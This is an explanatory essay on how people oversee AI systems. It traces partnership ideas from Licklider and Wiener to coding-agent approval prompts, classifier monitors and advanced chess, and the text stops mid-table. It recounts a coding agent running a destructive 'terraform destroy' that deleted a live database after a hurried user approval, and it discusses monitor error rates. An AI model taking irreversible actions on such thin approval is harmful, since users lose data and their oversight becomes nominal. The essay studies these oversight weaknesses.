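# Human-machine partnership in AI design, and how people oversee AI in practice

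## What a human-machine partnership asks of the human

In a human-machine partnership, a person and a computer share a task and the person keeps a stated role in it, usually choosing the goal and judging the result. Proposals for such partnerships go back at least to 1960, when the American psychologist J. C. R. Licklider described a close working partnership between people and computers, and designers of AI systems still make them. Designers often take it for granted that the person can fill this role and, in particular, can tell when the machine has gone wrong.

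A programmer working with a coding agent is a small present-day example. An agent is an AI system that plans and takes several actions with tools to reach a goal, and a coding agent edits files and runs commands on the programmer's own computer. Suppose a programmer has told Claude Code, the coding agent of the AI company Anthropic, to fix a bug. The agent changes some files, then shows a box asking for permission to run a command. In the example in Anthropic's documentation, the box contains a short description ("Run the test suite"), the command (`npm test`) and the question whether to proceed. The programmer can approve the command, approve it and skip future questions about commands that begin the same way, approve it and switch to a mode with far fewer questions, or refuse. A refusal ends the agent's turn unless the programmer adds a comment, which the agent receives as the reason before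 it continues working. Commands that only read, such as listing a folder or searching a file, run without a box.

That box is an approval prompt, which asks the user to allow or refuse one action before an agent takes it. The programmer who sees it is working in Manual mode, which used to be the normal way to use the product. In March 2026, Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026) announced a mode in which the software makes the permission decisions. Anthropic then made that mode the default for new sessions on several paid plans from August 14 (*Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, 2026). A programmer who wants to approve each command now generally has to choose Manual mode.

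### Who sets the goal, does the work, checks it and answers for it

Most arrangements between people and machines can be understood by asking who sets the goal, who does the work, who checks it, and who answers for the result. In the example, the programmer sets the goal and the agent does the work. The programmer checks the work at the prompt and again when reading the finished code, and has to answer to an employer or a customer if the fix breaks something. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) point out in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that the person trying to get a job done with the agent is also the person supervising it.

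Augmentation is the design aim of making a person more capable rather than replacing them. A tool that suggests the next line while a programmer types has this aim, and the programmer can still set the goal, choose the steps, do the work with some help, and check the result. Delegation means handing a task to a machine that chooses the steps and carries them out itself. *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) describes software practitioners who state goals in ordinary language and leave the agent to choose and carry out the concrete actions. Delegation does not determine who checks the work. Human oversight means that a person monitors a system and can correct, stop or overrule it, even if that person neither set the goal nor did any of the work. One product can aim to augment people, do so through delegation, and rely on human oversight as a safeguard, which is why people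 who praise or attack "partnership" with AI are so often talking about different things.

Anyone measuring the results of a partnership should distinguish a gain over the human alone from synergy. There is a gain if a person does better with AI than without it. Synergy is a stronger result, in which the person and the AI together do better than either does alone. If a doctor gets 70% of cases right, an AI system 90%, and the two together 85%, the doctor has gained 15 points, but there is no synergy because the system would have done better by itself.

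The person who answers for a result may not have understood the actions that produced it. Alexey Grigorev, an engineer who runs a large community for people learning data work, lost the live database of his course website in early 2026, as he recounts in Rootly's *Hey Claude, where's my database?*. He was using Claude Code on a new laptop to run Terraform, a tool that creates and deletes cloud infrastructure and keeps a "state" file listing what it manages. The state file was still on his old computer, so Terraform began to build everything again, creating about a hundred items where he expected five or six. He had switched permission prompts off, and the agent was already applying the change while he puzzled over the number. He stopped it and told it to delete only the new items. Meanwhile, he copied over his old files, and the agent unpacked the real state file into the working folder,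 so Terraform's list now included the live system. The agent then proposed running one `terraform destroy` instead of many separate deletions, and Grigorev agreed because he had not noticed that the state file had changed.

The command deleted the database and the backups Grigorev had counted on. Amazon's cloud service had kept a hidden copy, which took a day to recover. Fortune (2026) identified a small setup mistake on the new laptop as the root cause. Grigorev does not blame the agent. He set the goal and approved the command (in conversation, since there was no formal prompt), and he accepts responsibility. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), a survey of law and technology, gives a relevant test, which it calls tracing. It should be possible to trace a system's behaviour to a human who understood it and could influence it. Grigorev could influence the outcome, but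 he misunderstood what the command would do.

*On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024), by Sterz and colleagues, proposes four general conditions for an overseer to be effective: causal power (the person can change what happens), epistemic access (the person knows what is going on), self-control, and fitting intentions (the person means to do the job properly). By this standard, Grigorev had too little epistemic access. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) adds that good intentions have to last, so how an organisation designs the overseer's job matters as well as how it designs the screen. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS, 2025) regards oversight as effective when human involvement has a tangible positive effect on outcomes, and as a symbolic gesture otherwise.

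### Standing in the way, or standing by

A human is "in the loop" when the system cannot proceed at certain points without that person's decision, as with the programmer at the approval prompt. Many writers use the phrase more loosely. Mitchell and colleagues include people who label training data, and trace the present usage to aviation, autonomous weapons and machine learning, fields in which people had rather different roles. A person who only monitors the system and may step in is "on the loop". *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* adds a person "over the loop", who sets objectives and reviews overall performance, and recommends mixing these arrangements according to what is at stake.

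When a person is in the loop, the machine waits for their approval, so inattention causes delay, or leads them to start approving requests just to end the delay. A person on the loop has to notice trouble in time without anyone pointing to it, because the machine carries on unless they step in. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), a framework for human oversight, lists the ability to detect relevant cues among the preconditions of successful monitoring, and names poor interfaces, too little time and lapses of attention as obstacles. Auto mode in Claude Code puts the programmer mostly on the loop. A classifier, a second AI model that sorts actions into acceptable and unacceptable, checks the actions, and the programmer returns to approving them by hand if it blocks three in a row or twenty in a session.

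The timing of a person's checks matters as much as the person's position in the process. Verification means finding out whether a particular output or action is correct or acceptable. When the output is finished, such as an edited file, the programmer can read it, run the tests and restore the old version. Anthropic offers a mode for programmers who prefer to work this way, in which file edits go through and the programmer reviews them afterwards. Before an action happens, the person has to predict its effect, often from one line of text. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) reports that most approval prompts in real products show only the bare command on a single line, which gives the user very little information. For example, *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) describes the command `python3 setup.py`, which looks routine, but approving it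 permits whatever code the script contains. Of the 290 reports that paper analyses, 31 involve approval prompts that were uninformative in this way.

Checking beforehand is therefore harder, but for a deletion or a payment it may be the only check that prevents the harm. Mitchell and colleagues use this contrast to answer people who expect users to adapt to agents as they did to search engines. People using a search engine evaluate the page it returns, while people using an agent have to authorise steps in a plan that is already running.

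### The arithmetic of a human check

Suppose an agent proposes 1,000 actions, and 10 of them are harmful. The reviewer blocks 60% of the harmful actions and, through caution or misreading, 2% of the safe ones. The reviewer therefore blocks six harmful actions and approves four, and also blocks about 20 of the 990 safe actions. With about 26 actions blocked in total, the approval rate is 97.4%.

A reviewer who reads nothing and refuses 2.6% of the prompts at random would also have a 97.4% approval rate, but would stop only about one harmful action per 4,000 proposals on average.

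| Reviewer | Harmful actions stopped (of 10) | Safe actions refused (of 990) | Approval rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocks 60% of harmful, 2% of safe | 6 | about 20 | 97.4% |
| Refuses 2.6% at random | about 0.3 | about 26 | 97.4% |
| Blocks all harmful, 1.6% of safe | 10 | about 16 | 97.4% |
| Blocks all harmful, no safe | 10 | 0 | 99% |
| Approves everything | 0 | 0 | 100% |

The best reviewer in the table has a higher approval rate than the middling one. To see why, write *p* for the share of actions that are harmful, *h* for the share of harmful actions the reviewer blocks, and *f* for the share of safe actions the reviewer blocks. Then:

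approval rate = 1 − [*p* × *h* + (1 − *p*) × *f*]

When *p* is 1%, changing *h* from zero to 100% moves the approval rate by only one percentage point. The rate reflects almost entirely *f*, the refusal of safe actions. In ordinary use nobody knows *p* either, so an observer has one number and three unknowns. Engineers usually report the two kinds of mistake separately. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* lists a false-negative rate of 40% (the share of dangerous actions that get through) and a false-positive rate of 2% (the share of harmless actions blocked) for the first reviewer in its table.

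Psychologists' standard method for handling this is signal detection theory, which *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) applies to people who oversee AI. The theory distinguishes between how well someone can tell good from bad (sensitivity) and how readily they reject things (the criterion). *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), which applies the theory to AI models acting as overseers, explains that a judge's score can change because the judge has become better at telling good from bad or only because it has become more inclined to reject things, and that these call for opposite remedies. On the usual scale, where zero means no ability to tell the two apart, the 60%-and-2% reviewer has a sensitivity of about 2.3 and the random refuser has a sensitivity of zero.

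Anthropic reports that Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts, and takes this as a sign that many approve by reflex. They may, but the rate alone is not enough to establish this. It is equally consistent with the first three reviewers in the table, and Anthropic grants that most of the prompts are probably for safe, routine commands. Anthropic has better evidence from an experiment that showed 1,053 paid testers one plainly dangerous command each. Only 13.6% refused it, which is a direct measurement of *h* and well below the 60% assumed in the example. Harm can also get through with a person's explicit approval. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) reports an experiment in which one group wrote its own permission rules for an agent. Of the 148 overreaching actions that went ahead in that group, the participants had themselves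 approved 133.

Two well-known tendencies lower *h*. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion when it is wrong. Approval fatigue is the decline in attention that comes with answering many approval prompts. If fatigue took the reviewer from blocking 60% of harmful actions to blocking 10%, with nothing else changed, the approval rate would rise from 97.4% to 97.9%, and nobody watching a dashboard would notice. Mitchell and colleagues suggest also tracking review time, because a drop in review time while the approval rate stays level is a warning sign. They also suggest planting known errors to see whether the reviewer catches them, which comes closer to measuring *h* itself.

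Reviewing 1,000 prompts at five seconds each takes about 83 minutes, or roughly 14 minutes for each harm stopped, and five seconds is not long to work out what a script will do. In the same time, a reviewer could spend 50 seconds on each of 100 well-chosen actions, but someone or something has to choose them, and a harmful action left out gets no check. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) treats the reviewer's attention as a limited resource. In its model, each extra question wears the reviewer down a little, so past some point a system that asks more often is less safe. The result comes from modelling, with no human reviewers in the study, but it weakens the assumption that one more prompt can only help.

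### What each kind of evidence can show

Documents, from research proposals to product pages, show what designers intended and what they assumed about users, but not what users did. Experiments can plant a known error and count who catches it, but participants know they are in a study, and Anthropic's testers were also working on code that was not their own. Usage records cover real work on a large scale, but they record clicks and seldom show whether anyone read the prompt or whether the action was harmful. Anthropic notes that agents are also hard to study because they change quickly and have no agreed definition. Interviews give people's reasons, but people may describe the checking they intend to do rather than the checking they do. Salerno and colleagues cite an eye-tracking study that found such a gap between code reviewers' stated intentions and their behaviour. Case reports show step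 by step how a failure unfolded, but not how common it is, and they need careful reading. The OECD's *AI Coding Assistant Accidentally Deletes 2.5 Years of Website Data* (2026), whose summary is labelled "AI generated", reports that Grigorev lost two and a half years of data, but by his own account he recovered it.

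## Proposals from 1960 to 1999 and their early critics

### How long a person has to judge

Licklider (1960), in *Man-Computer Symbiosis*, drew on a record he had kept of his own working hours in the spring and summer of 1957. He had found no study of how technical people spend their thinking time, so he studied himself, though he knew that one person was a poor sample. He spent about 85% of his "thinking" time getting into a position to think, decide or learn something he needed to know. For example, he wanted to compare six experiments on how well listeners understand speech through noise. No two experimenters had measured the ratio of speech to noise in the same way, so he spent several hours making their figures comparable and then only a few seconds seeing what he wanted to know.

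Licklider concluded that a machine should take over the searching, calculating and plotting, while people set the goals, formed the hypotheses, chose the criteria and evaluated the results. The computer would turn a hypothesis into a model, test it against data and display the results. He also expected it to make some elementary evaluations of possible courses of action where the statistics allowed.

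He wanted a desk surface for judging results, on which the person and the computer could both write and draw. The person would sketch a graph or a table, the computer would redraw it neatly, and the person could correct the data or check a set of instructions before it went into the main memory. Hardly any of this existed at the time. On most computers, the fastest way to exchange information with the user was at best an electric typewriter.

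Checking looks easy in the speech example because Licklider had already converted the figures himself. Once they were comparable, the answer took seconds. Several hours with six sets of definitions would have taught him which figures he could trust, and someone who receives only the finished graph would not learn this. He counted those hours as clerical overhead. If they were also how he came to know the material, a machine that does this work for people takes away some of their ability to evaluate the result.

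The time a person had to judge depended on the work. A scientist could take as long as the problem needed. Licklider thought a company president would want a computer partner only as a hobby, because business usually moves slowly enough for briefings and conferences. A military commander, however, could not safely count on having more than ten minutes for a critical decision. Licklider imagined a commander directing a battle with the computers of 1960. The commander would formulate the problem one day, spend the next with a programmer, and a week later receive a 20-foot sheet of numbers suggesting a tactic that someone ought to simulate. The battle would be over by then. Licklider therefore wanted a machine fast enough for the commander to use during the battle, but he did not ask whether the commander could follow its work at that speed.

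Licklider distinguished his partnership from some existing large information and control systems, in which human operators mainly did whatever engineers had failed to automate. These operators, he observed, were there "more to help than to be helped", and he suggested calling such systems "humanly extended machines". Yet he gave people in his own scheme one of the same duties, handling very improbable situations. He reasoned that many small probabilities add up. If a system can fail in 1,000 independent ways, each with a chance of one in 10,000 on a given day, the chance of at least one failure that day is about 9.5%. Nobody can program for every one of these cases, so a person has to be ready for them.

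Licklider did not expect the partnership to last, conceding that machines alone would probably do most thinking in the distant future. He cited a study group's estimate, made for the Air Force, that machines would not do much militarily significant thinking by themselves before 1980. That left perhaps five years to develop the partnership and 15 to use it, though he added that the 15 "may be 10 or 500". People had to tell computers which steps to take, but Licklider expected computers in due course to work out their own procedures for reaching a stated goal, as people do for each other. A person who states only a goal has to find out afterwards which steps the computer took.

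The mathematician Norbert Wiener thought that people who found out only afterwards what a machine had done could easily be too late to change its course. Wiener taught at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and had written *Cybernetics*, a book on control and communication in living things and machines. *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (Wiener, 1960) appeared in *Science* two months after Licklider's paper, but it was not a reply, since Wiener had already given the argument as a lecture in December 1959. He attacked the common belief that nothing comes out of a machine except what people put in, and that people can therefore always step in and change its course.

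His counterexample was a program that played checkers (draughts). The program scored possible moves by weighing factors such as pieces gained and freedom to move. Periodically, it stopped playing, reviewed past games, and changed the weights to those that best fit the wins. After 10 to 20 hours of this, it could beat its programmer, who had chosen the factors but had not foreseen the weights or the resulting tactics.

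Wiener accepted that people might eventually be able to understand any machine, but he argued that they might take longer to understand it than it takes to act, just as a driver who sees a wall and brakes may hit it before the brakes take hold. People could then criticise the machine only long after the criticism had stopped being useful.

He added that the power to stop a machine is not enough. A patient with locomotor ataxia has sound muscles and motor nerves but cannot stand up, because the patient gets no reliable signals about the position of the body. A person with a working off switch may be just as helpless if they don't know when to use it. Sterz and colleagues made the same distinction 64 years later, when they listed causal power and epistemic access as separate conditions of effective oversight.

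People should therefore do some of their checking before the machine starts. Wiener imagined a learning machine that decides when to fire the missiles in a nuclear war. Humanity would not survive enough real nuclear wars to train it, so it would have to learn from war games. If the rules for winning the game differed from what the country wanted, the machine might win on points at the cost of national survival. He wrote that when an action is too fast and irrevocable to interrupt, people "had better be quite sure" that the purpose they put into the machine is the one they really want, but he gave no method for making sure.

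Wiener's evidence consists of the checkers program, analogies and fables, and his examples do not all make the same point. One is a bottle factory programmed for maximum output, whose owner goes bankrupt because he learns six months too late that he should have stopped production. He had time to act, and a monthly count of unsold bottles would have saved him. A missile launch leaves no time for such checks. Better reporting can therefore make oversight of a slow process work, but for a fast and irreversible one it may only help people understand afterwards what went wrong. Licklider's scientist is clearly in the slow case, while his commander, who has ten minutes to judge a plan based on calculations nobody can follow in that time, is much closer to the fast one.

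### Seeing the work and supervising it

Wiener asked for human understanding to keep pace with machine performance. Douglas Engelbart, an engineer at the Stanford Research Institute (SRI), worked out a programme for improving the human side under a contract from the Air Force Office of Scientific Research. His aim in *Augmenting Human Intellect* (Engelbart, 1962) was to make people better able to approach complex problems, understand them and find solutions. He thought people could gain much more from better ways to use the intelligence they had, and doubted that a lack of intelligence was usually what held them back.

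Engelbart sorted these means into physical artifacts, the language in which a person thinks about the problem, methods of working, and training. He wanted to improve the whole system, "a trained human being together with his artifacts, language, and methodology", and he expected a change to any one part to change the others. A person who has grown up without cars has the senses and muscles to drive, but can drive safely through traffic only after learning in small steps. By the same reasoning, someone who gets a powerful computer without new methods or training has only part of the system. On this view, designers and teachers have to develop people's ability to judge the machine's work, an ability Licklider had mostly taken for granted.

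To show what he meant, Engelbart wrote a short story about an architect who designs a house for a steep hillside, using a screen three feet on a side and a computer nicknamed the "clerk". The architect marks two points and the distance between them appears. He enters a line and sees an excavation appear in the slope, then adds floors and walls. He looks at the structure from the road above, moves it about five feet and looks again. When he asks whether sunlight from the windows could blind a driver, the clerk calculates that in midsummer one window will cast a strong glare on the road for half an hour from six in the morning.

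The architect judges one small change at a time, within moments of making it and before any work begins on the real hillside. He can also store the design on tape with the reasoning behind it, so that another architect, the builder or the client can review it and add notes. These conditions are favorable for checking, but checking still depends on the architect knowing what to ask. He finds the glare because he thought of the driver, and the clerk never gives a wrong answer for him to catch. Engelbart presented the scene as an illustration and called his framework rudimentary, so the scene shows what he hoped for but not how well a real architect would check.

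Engelbart recommended pursuing the quickest gains first and using them to speed up the later ones, beginning with a prototype to help computer programmers. He became famous for the computer mouse and for a 1968 demonstration of interactive computing that people now call the "Mother of All Demos". *Historic Firsts*, a page on a website devoted to his work, notes that the technology was never his main concern.

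Engelbart's architect directs every change, but this was often impractical in the work that Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank studied at MIT's Man-Machine Systems Lab. *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978) reviewed the remote control of underwater vehicles and their mechanical arms. Divers were reaching the limits of safe depth, and engineers did not know how to build a robot that could do unfamiliar jobs on the sea floor by itself. The Office of Naval Research sponsored Sheridan's work on the problem, according to a scanned report from the Naval Ocean Systems Center (2026), a Navy laboratory that was developing its own arm for a free-swimming submersible.

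The lab's answer was supervisory control, in which a machine with sensors and a computer works by itself for short periods under restricted conditions, while a person monitors it from a distance and occasionally takes the controls or reprograms it. Thurston Brooks, a master's student of Sheridan's, developed such a system with support from MIT's Sea Grant programme, and *Superman* (Brooks and Sheridan, 1979) described it. To remove a nut from a bolt, the operator moved the arm to the nut and pressed buttons to enter a string of commands. The arm gripped the nut, turned it half a revolution and pulled. If the resistance exceeded a level the operator had set, the nut was still on the thread, so the arm let go and repeated the cycle. Otherwise, the nut was free and control returned to the operator.

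The operator therefore judged the procedure and left each individual turn to the machine. Before saving a string of commands, the operator could run it to check that it worked. The operator could interrupt it at once by pressing a stop button or pulling on the control stick. The operator was well placed to supervise, because the arm moved slowly enough to watch and the operator had written the program. However, the operator steered with a "master" arm that the remote "slave" arm copied, and after a spell of automatic work the two were no longer in the same position. The system needed a transition state to remove this mismatch before the operator could steer again.

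Sheridan and Verplank's report is best known for its ten-level scale of automation. Sheridan later wrote in *Modeling Human–System Interaction* that the scale was meant to counter the tendency to think of a system as either automated or not. In the version that Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) gave in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, the person does everything at level 1, and the computer offers a full set of alternatives at level 2. At successively higher levels, the person approves a proposed action, can only veto it, or only hears about it afterwards. At level 10, the computer acts without involving the person. The approval prompts of a present-day coding agent belong around the middle of the scale, and a mode in which the software makes the permission decisions belongs higher up.

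Some critics complained that the scale did not tell designers which level to choose. *Modeling Human–System Interaction* replies that the scale was never meant to do so. Shneiderman (2020) objected that a single scale implies that more automation must mean less human control. He proposed separate scales for automation and human control so that designers could aim for high levels of both. The scale also leaves out how well placed the person is to decide. It assigns the same level whether the person studies a proposal for an hour before approving it, approves it in one second, or does not understand it.

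### What monitoring does to the monitor

Sheridan's group expected computers to take over some human functions while making greater demands on others. The National Research Council's *Supervisory Control Systems* (1983) described a growing number of operators in such jobs, with "very high levels of responsibility and very little to do". Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, explained in *Ironies of Automation* (1983) why this work prepares operators poorly for the moments when they are needed. Bainbridge looked mainly at plants that run continuous industrial processes, with some examples from aircraft cockpits.

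Bainbridge started with a designer who considers the operator unreliable and tries to replace the operator with automation. The designer cannot automate everything, so the operator still has to do the rest, which may be an arbitrary collection of tasks that nobody has planned support for. Licklider had noticed such leftover tasks in 1960. These tasks usually include watching the automatic system and taking over when it goes wrong, and Bainbridge examined what a person needs to do each one.

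Experiments on vigilance, such as those of N. H. Mackworth (1950), had led psychologists to conclude that even a highly motivated person can pay attention for only about half an hour to a source on which very little happens. Bainbridge inferred that people cannot do the basic job of monitoring for unlikely faults, and that an automatic alarm has to do it. Someone then has to notice if the alarm fails, but an operator who has seen the system run acceptably for a long time will not be looking. Managers sometimes try to enforce attention by having operators write readings in a log, but she pointed out that people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

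Even if the alarm works and the operator turns to the controls, they still don't know the current state of the process. People who ran a plant by hand sometimes came into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before taking over, to get a feel for what the plant was doing. In that time they made predictions and decisions about where the process was heading, which were much more useful than a list of readings. An operator who has been standing by has not done this. If the fault needs a quick response, the operator has to act on very little information and put off decisions that depend on the wider state of the plant.

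The operator's manual skill also deteriorates without use. Experienced operators move a process to a new level smoothly, with few adjustments, while beginners overcorrect and make the output swing around the target. A formerly experienced operator who has spent months monitoring may overcorrect like a beginner, and then find it hard to tell whether a strange reading comes from the original fault or from the last correction. The operator takes over when something is already wrong with the plant, and so needs more skill than on an ordinary day.

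Knowledge of how the process works also fades without use, because people most easily remember what they use often. Classroom teaching is a poor substitute for practice, since people learn how a process works by trying things and seeing the result. Bainbridge reported a concern that the automated plants of her time relied on the skills of monitors who had once been manual operators, and that later operators would not have those skills.

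She also concluded that even an alert and practised monitor "has been given an impossible task". A company installs a computer because it makes certain decisions faster than a person, using more factors and more exact criteria. The person therefore cannot check the computer as it runs to see that it is following its rules correctly, and can judge only whether its decisions look acceptable in a general way. But if the company installed the computer because human judgement was not good enough, it is unclear why human judgement should determine which decisions are acceptable.

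Among possible remedies, Bainbridge suggested that a plant should shut itself down if shutdown is cheap and simple. If a failure develops within seconds, only an automatic response can deal with it. If engineers cannot make that response reliable and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, they should not build the plant. A well-practised operator may be able to handle a failure that allows a few minutes to respond. To keep operators in practice, she suggested letting them control the process by hand for a short period in each shift, or having them use a simulator if that is not possible. No simulator can reproduce a fault that nobody has thought of, so training has to teach general strategies for solving problems.

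Bainbridge also wanted automatic systems to fail obviously, because automatic control can hide a growing fault by correcting for it until the trend is beyond control. If a person must check a computer's decisions in detail, the computer has to reach them by methods and at a speed the person can follow, even if this is technically less efficient, which may remove some of the reason for automating. She also described a study by A. R. Ephrath in which performance got worse with computer assistance, because the operators made the decisions anyway and then had to check the computer's as well. Her last irony is that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need a person to step in, may need the largest investment in training operators.

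*Ironies of Automation* is a five-page review of other people's studies. Its half-hour limit applies to someone watching for a rare signal, as a person on the loop does. A programmer answering an agent's approval prompts gets signals all the time, and may stop reading them because nearly all are harmless. The paper's points about current knowledge and skill apply to both people, since a programmer who has not followed an agent's last 50 steps is as poorly prepared to judge the next one as an operator called to an unfamiliar alarm. These points also make Licklider's reliance on people for very improbable situations look much less safe, because people in a well-automated system have practised those situations least.

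### Acting, asking or waiting

By the 1990s, people were asking the same questions about ordinary office software, where the stakes were much lower. Ben Shneiderman, who worked on human-computer interaction at the University of Maryland, and Pattie Maes of the MIT Media Laboratory debated them at two conferences in 1997. Shneiderman and Maes (1997) contains excerpts from the debates, which set direct manipulation against interface agents.

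Shneiderman favoured direct manipulation, in which the user sees the objects of interest on the screen and works on them by pointing, as when moving a file by dragging its icon. Each step is small, quick and reversible, and its result appears immediately. He argued that software designed this way is easier to understand, predict and control than software that acts by itself, and that users should keep control and responsibility. The organisers' press release, CHI 97 (1997), added to his case the claim that most people want control and a sense of accomplishment.

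Maes argued for software agents, which in the 1990s meant programs that observe what a user is doing and take some actions on the user's behalf. Their main attraction was the one named in the title of her earlier article, "Agents that Reduce Work and Information Overload". With direct manipulation, the user has to start every step. For example, someone who gets an email suggesting lunch on Thursday has to open the calendar, find the day, enter the time and type a subject. An agent could read the message and prepare the appointment.

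Checking takes effort in either design. With direct manipulation, users check each step as they work, like the architect in Engelbart's story. Each check is easy, but the labour grows with the number of steps. An agent saves that labour but leaves the user to judge a finished result, or to discover an action that nobody wanted. Which design is better depends on how often the agent guesses correctly and how serious a wrong guess is.

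*Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces*, a 1999 paper by Eric Horvitz of Microsoft Research, proposed calculating when software should act for its user. Horvitz saw value in both automated agents and interfaces that users control directly, but he thought agents tended to guess badly what users wanted, act at the wrong moment and give users too little chance to steer or correct them. His test case was LookOut, a working prototype that ran on top of Microsoft's Outlook email and calendar program. When the user opened a message, LookOut estimated the probability that the user would want to see the calendar or schedule a meeting, using a text classifier that Horvitz's team had first trained on about 1,000 messages, half of them relevant to scheduling. Depending on that probability, LookOut did nothing, asked the user, or went ahead.

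To decide between acting and waiting, Horvitz gave a value between 0 and 1, called a utility, to each of the four possible outcomes. The numbers here are invented for illustration:

| | User wants the calendar | User does not want it |
|---|---|---|
| System opens it | 1.0 | 0.4 |
| System does nothing | 0.6 | 1.0 |

The 0.6 reflects the small trouble of opening the calendar by hand, and the 0.4 the annoyance of a window that covers what the user was reading. Write *p* for the probability that the user wants the action. The expected utility of each choice is the average of its two outcomes, weighted by their probabilities:

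acting = *p* × u(act, wanted) + (1 − *p*) × u(act, unwanted)

waiting = *p* × u(wait, wanted) + (1 − *p*) × u(wait, unwanted)

At the threshold the two are equal. Setting one equal to the other and collecting terms gives:

*p* × [u(act, wanted) − u(wait, wanted)] = (1 − *p*) × [u(wait, unwanted) − u(act, unwanted)]

The left-hand bracket is the benefit *B* of acting when the user wants the action, and the right-hand bracket is the cost *C* of acting when the user does not. Solving for *p* gives the threshold:

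*p*\* = *C* / (*B* + *C*)

In the example, *B* is 1.0 − 0.6 = 0.4 and *C* is 1.0 − 0.4 = 0.6, so the threshold is 0.6. If the classifier gives a probability of 0.7, acting has an expected utility of 0.82 and waiting 0.72, so the system should open the calendar. At 0.5 the expected utilities are 0.70 and 0.80, so it should wait. The threshold changes with the circumstances. If the user is concentrating hard on something else, an unwanted window might be worth only 0.1, which raises *C* to 0.9 and the threshold to about 0.69.

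The same formula shows why deleting a file differs from opening a calendar window. If deleting a file for the user saves only a moment's work (*B* = 0.02) and deleting one the user wanted to keep is the worst outcome on the scale (*C* = 1), the threshold is about 0.98, so a system that is 95% sure should leave the file alone.

Asking the user is a third option. Suppose a question is worth 0.9 if the user wants the action, slightly less than getting it without being asked, and 0.8 if the user does not want it and has to say no. With the calendar values in the table, the system should do nothing when *p* is below 0.4, ask when it is between 0.4 and 0.8, and act when it is above 0.8.

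These figures depend on the user reading the question and answering it correctly. Suppose instead that the user says yes by reflex to half of the unwanted actions. Each wrong yes brings both the unwanted window and the interruption, an outcome worth perhaps 0.2, so asking about an unwanted action is now worth 0.5, the average of 0.8 and 0.2. Asking then beats waiting only when *p* is above 0.625, and beats acting only when *p* is below 0.5. No probability satisfies both, so the system should never ask. An approval prompt is worth the interruption only if enough people read it, so a designer who uses this method needs to measure how many do.

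LookOut made its work easy to check. The user saw a filled-in appointment and could edit it before saving. If the program could not work out a day and time, it showed a whole week and left the choice to the user. Horvitz's team also measured how long people spent on a message before they turned to the calendar, and found that the time rose with the length of the message up to a point. They used this finding to delay offers of help until the user was likely to be ready. Users could set the values themselves, or just the two thresholds.

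The formula accounts for the probability that the user wants an action, but not for whether the action will do what the user expects. This omission matters little for an appointment on a screen, because the user can see the result and change it. But Grigorev wanted his duplicate infrastructure gone and agreed to the command that was supposed to remove it, so even with a perfect estimate of his wishes, the agent would have gone ahead under the formula.

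## Proposals and product promises since 2000

### What chess players added to their machines

Horvitz designed LookOut to guess what its user wanted. In chess the goal is already known, so a partnership between a player and a computer raises the narrower question of whether the person can improve on the computer's choice of move. Garry Kasparov, then the world's leading player, tried such a partnership in 1998, a year after he lost a match to IBM's supercomputer Deep Blue.

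In *The Chess Master and the Computer*, Kasparov (2010) describes a match he played against the Bulgarian grandmaster Veselin Topalov in León, Spain. Each player had a PC running the chess program of his choice and a database of a few million past games. Kasparov called the format Advanced Chess. The computers handled tactics, so the players could think about strategy instead of worrying about blunders, although they had little time on the clock to consult the machines.

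A month earlier, Kasparov had beaten Topalov 4–0 at rapid chess without computers. The León match ended 3–3, and Kasparov concluded that the machine had cancelled his advantage in calculating tactics. The two matches total only ten games, which is limited evidence for that conclusion. The computers also did not play against either man unaided, so the León match could not show that a player and a computer together were stronger than either alone. It suggests that the same machine may help the weaker of two players more.

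In 2005, the website Playchess.com held a "freestyle" chess tournament open to any combination of people and computers. Several groups of strong grandmasters, attracted by the prize money, entered with several computers each. Teams of people and machines did better than the strongest computers playing alone. Hydra, a supercomputer built for chess, was no match for a strong human player with a fairly weak laptop. The best computers were by then at least as good as the best people, so the teams seem to have played better than either could alone.

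The winners were two American amateurs, Steven Cramton and Zackary Stephen, who used three computers at once. According to Kasparov, their skill at "coaching" the computers to look deeply into particular positions outweighed the grandmasters' better understanding of chess and other entrants' faster machines. He concluded that a weak human with a machine and a better process beat a strong computer alone and, more remarkably, a strong human with a machine and a worse process.

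The ranking comes from one tournament, and nobody measured the quality of each team's process separately from its result. The amateurs had a good method, but they may also have been lucky. At León, where two elite players competed using similar equipment, famous players kept winning. According to *The Rise and Fall*, a history of the format, Viswanathan Anand won the three editions from 1999 to 2001 and Vladimir Kramnik won in 2002.

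Business writers preferred the amateurs' story. strategy+business' *The Sore Loser and the Supercomputer* uses it to argue that working alongside machines could improve "any number of results". The article wrongly places the amateurs' victory in the matches Kasparov organised in the 1990s. Kasparov also generalised, saying in an interview with Holodny (2017) that people should look at a machine's results and accept that it reaches decisions differently, and that the human role was to direct its calculating power for human benefit.

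Chess engines kept improving. In a 2014 essay for *Wired*, the technology writer Kevin Kelly reported that "centaurs", or human-computer teams, had won 53 games in that year's Freestyle Battle and engines alone 42. The teams still seemed to have an edge, though the totals also depend on how many of each took part. ChessBase's *Kasparov on machine intelligence* now puts engines at about 3600 on the Elo scale, which predicts scores from differences in rating. Kasparov's highest rating was 2851. A player rated *d* points below an opponent should score 1 / (1 + 10^(*d*/400)) points per game, so Kasparov at his peak should score about 1.3 points in 100 games against an engine. This estimate is rough because engines earn their ratings mostly against each other.

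A gap that wide changes what a human partner can usefully do. Suppose an engine chooses 40 moves in a game and its partner replaces half of the poor ones with better moves, but also spoils 3% of the good ones by overruling them. The numbers are invented, and the player is equally good in both rows:

| Engine's poor moves per game | Poor moves the player repairs | Good moves the player spoils | Effect of the player |
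|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2 | about 1.1 | about 0.9 moves better |
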